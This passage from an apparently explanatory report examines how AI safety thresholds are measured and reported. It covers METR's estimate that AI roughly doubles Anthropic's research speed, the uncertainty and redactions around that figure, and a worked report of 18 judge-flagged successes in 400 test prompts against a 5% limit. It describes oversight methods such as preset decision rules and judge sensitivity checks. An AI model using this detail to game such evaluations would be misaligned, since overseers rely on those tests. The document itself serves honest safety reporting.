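The public version of Anthropic's report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That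 seems right, because "less than two" doesn't show how close the estimate was to the limit.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models available in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR published its own estimates in November, after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures, which compare recent progress with the rate before late 2025.

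| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Index combining many benchmarks | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment | around 2× (1.3× or 3× would not be surprising) |

On a logarithmic scale, 1.9 is about 0.3 standard errors below 2. According to Brinsa, the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The second and third rows show that such choices can matter at least as much as the measured error.

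The result also depends on the choice of estimand. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the limit applies only to that part, an overall factor of 1.9 becomes about 1.7. METR also measured progress relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the limit refers to a time before AI sped up research. If AI was already helping during METR's baseline period, the factor relative to Anthropic's baseline would be higher. More data on the same index would not settle either question.

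The range from 1.3 to 3 is a judgment, not a confidence interval, although Mowshowitz (2026) labelled it a "CI" in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers also have limited ability to check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

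Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Its policy applies if the acceleration is observed or expected, and the company based its decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. It therefore didn't need to settle whether the current acceleration factor was 1.9 or 2.1.

Outsiders will find a forecast harder to check than a measurement, especially if the forecast is published without an interval. But under this policy a forecast can only add a reason to treat the threshold as met, because it can't cancel an observed crossing. The strict rule would have had the same result here, because METR's interval extends to 2.8 and so doesn't rule out a true factor of 2 or more.

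### A worked report of a borderline result

The table below shows how a developer could report the running example of 18 successes in 400 prompts against a 5% limit. It includes two hypothetical details: four more responses scored exactly at the judge's cut-off, and the developer had people label 100 successes and 100 other responses to check the judge.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Share of prompts, in the population from which the test prompts were drawn, that get a response the judge marks as a success on a single attempt |
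| Items and runs | 400 independent prompts, one response each; first and only test of this version |
| Result | 18 successes, or 4.5% |
| 95% interval | 2.7% to 7.0% (Clopper–Pearson, for new prompts) |
| Distance to the limit | 0.5 percentage points, or 0.46 standard errors, below 5% |
| Preset rule | Pass with 12 or fewer successes, fail with 28 or more, otherwise unresolved; unresolved models get the same safeguards as failed ones |
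| Verdict | Unresolved |
| Sensitivity to the judge's errors | 2.8% after correction, with an interval of 0% to 6.7%, if the judge flags 90% of true successes and 2% of other responses |
| Sensitivity to the judge's cut-off | 22 successes, or 5.5%, if scores exactly at the cut-off count; still unresolved |
| Sensitivity to the limit | Pass at limits of about 6.6% or higher, fail at limits below about 2.9%, unresolved in between |

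The developer could summarise this as "The measured rate was 4.5%, and the test was too small to show whether the true rate is within the 5% limit." Readers who prefer another limit or decision rule can apply it to the same numbers.

The report includes the preset rule and the number of earlier tests so that readers can check whether the developer picked a convenient rule after seeing the results or reported only the best of several results.

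The two checks on the judge move the estimate in opposite directions, to 2.8% and 5.5%. Each change is at least about as large as the standard error, so better evidence about the judge could be as valuable as more prompts. The developer should still rescore the same responses under each definition and publish the counts, which takes very little effort compared with running a new test.
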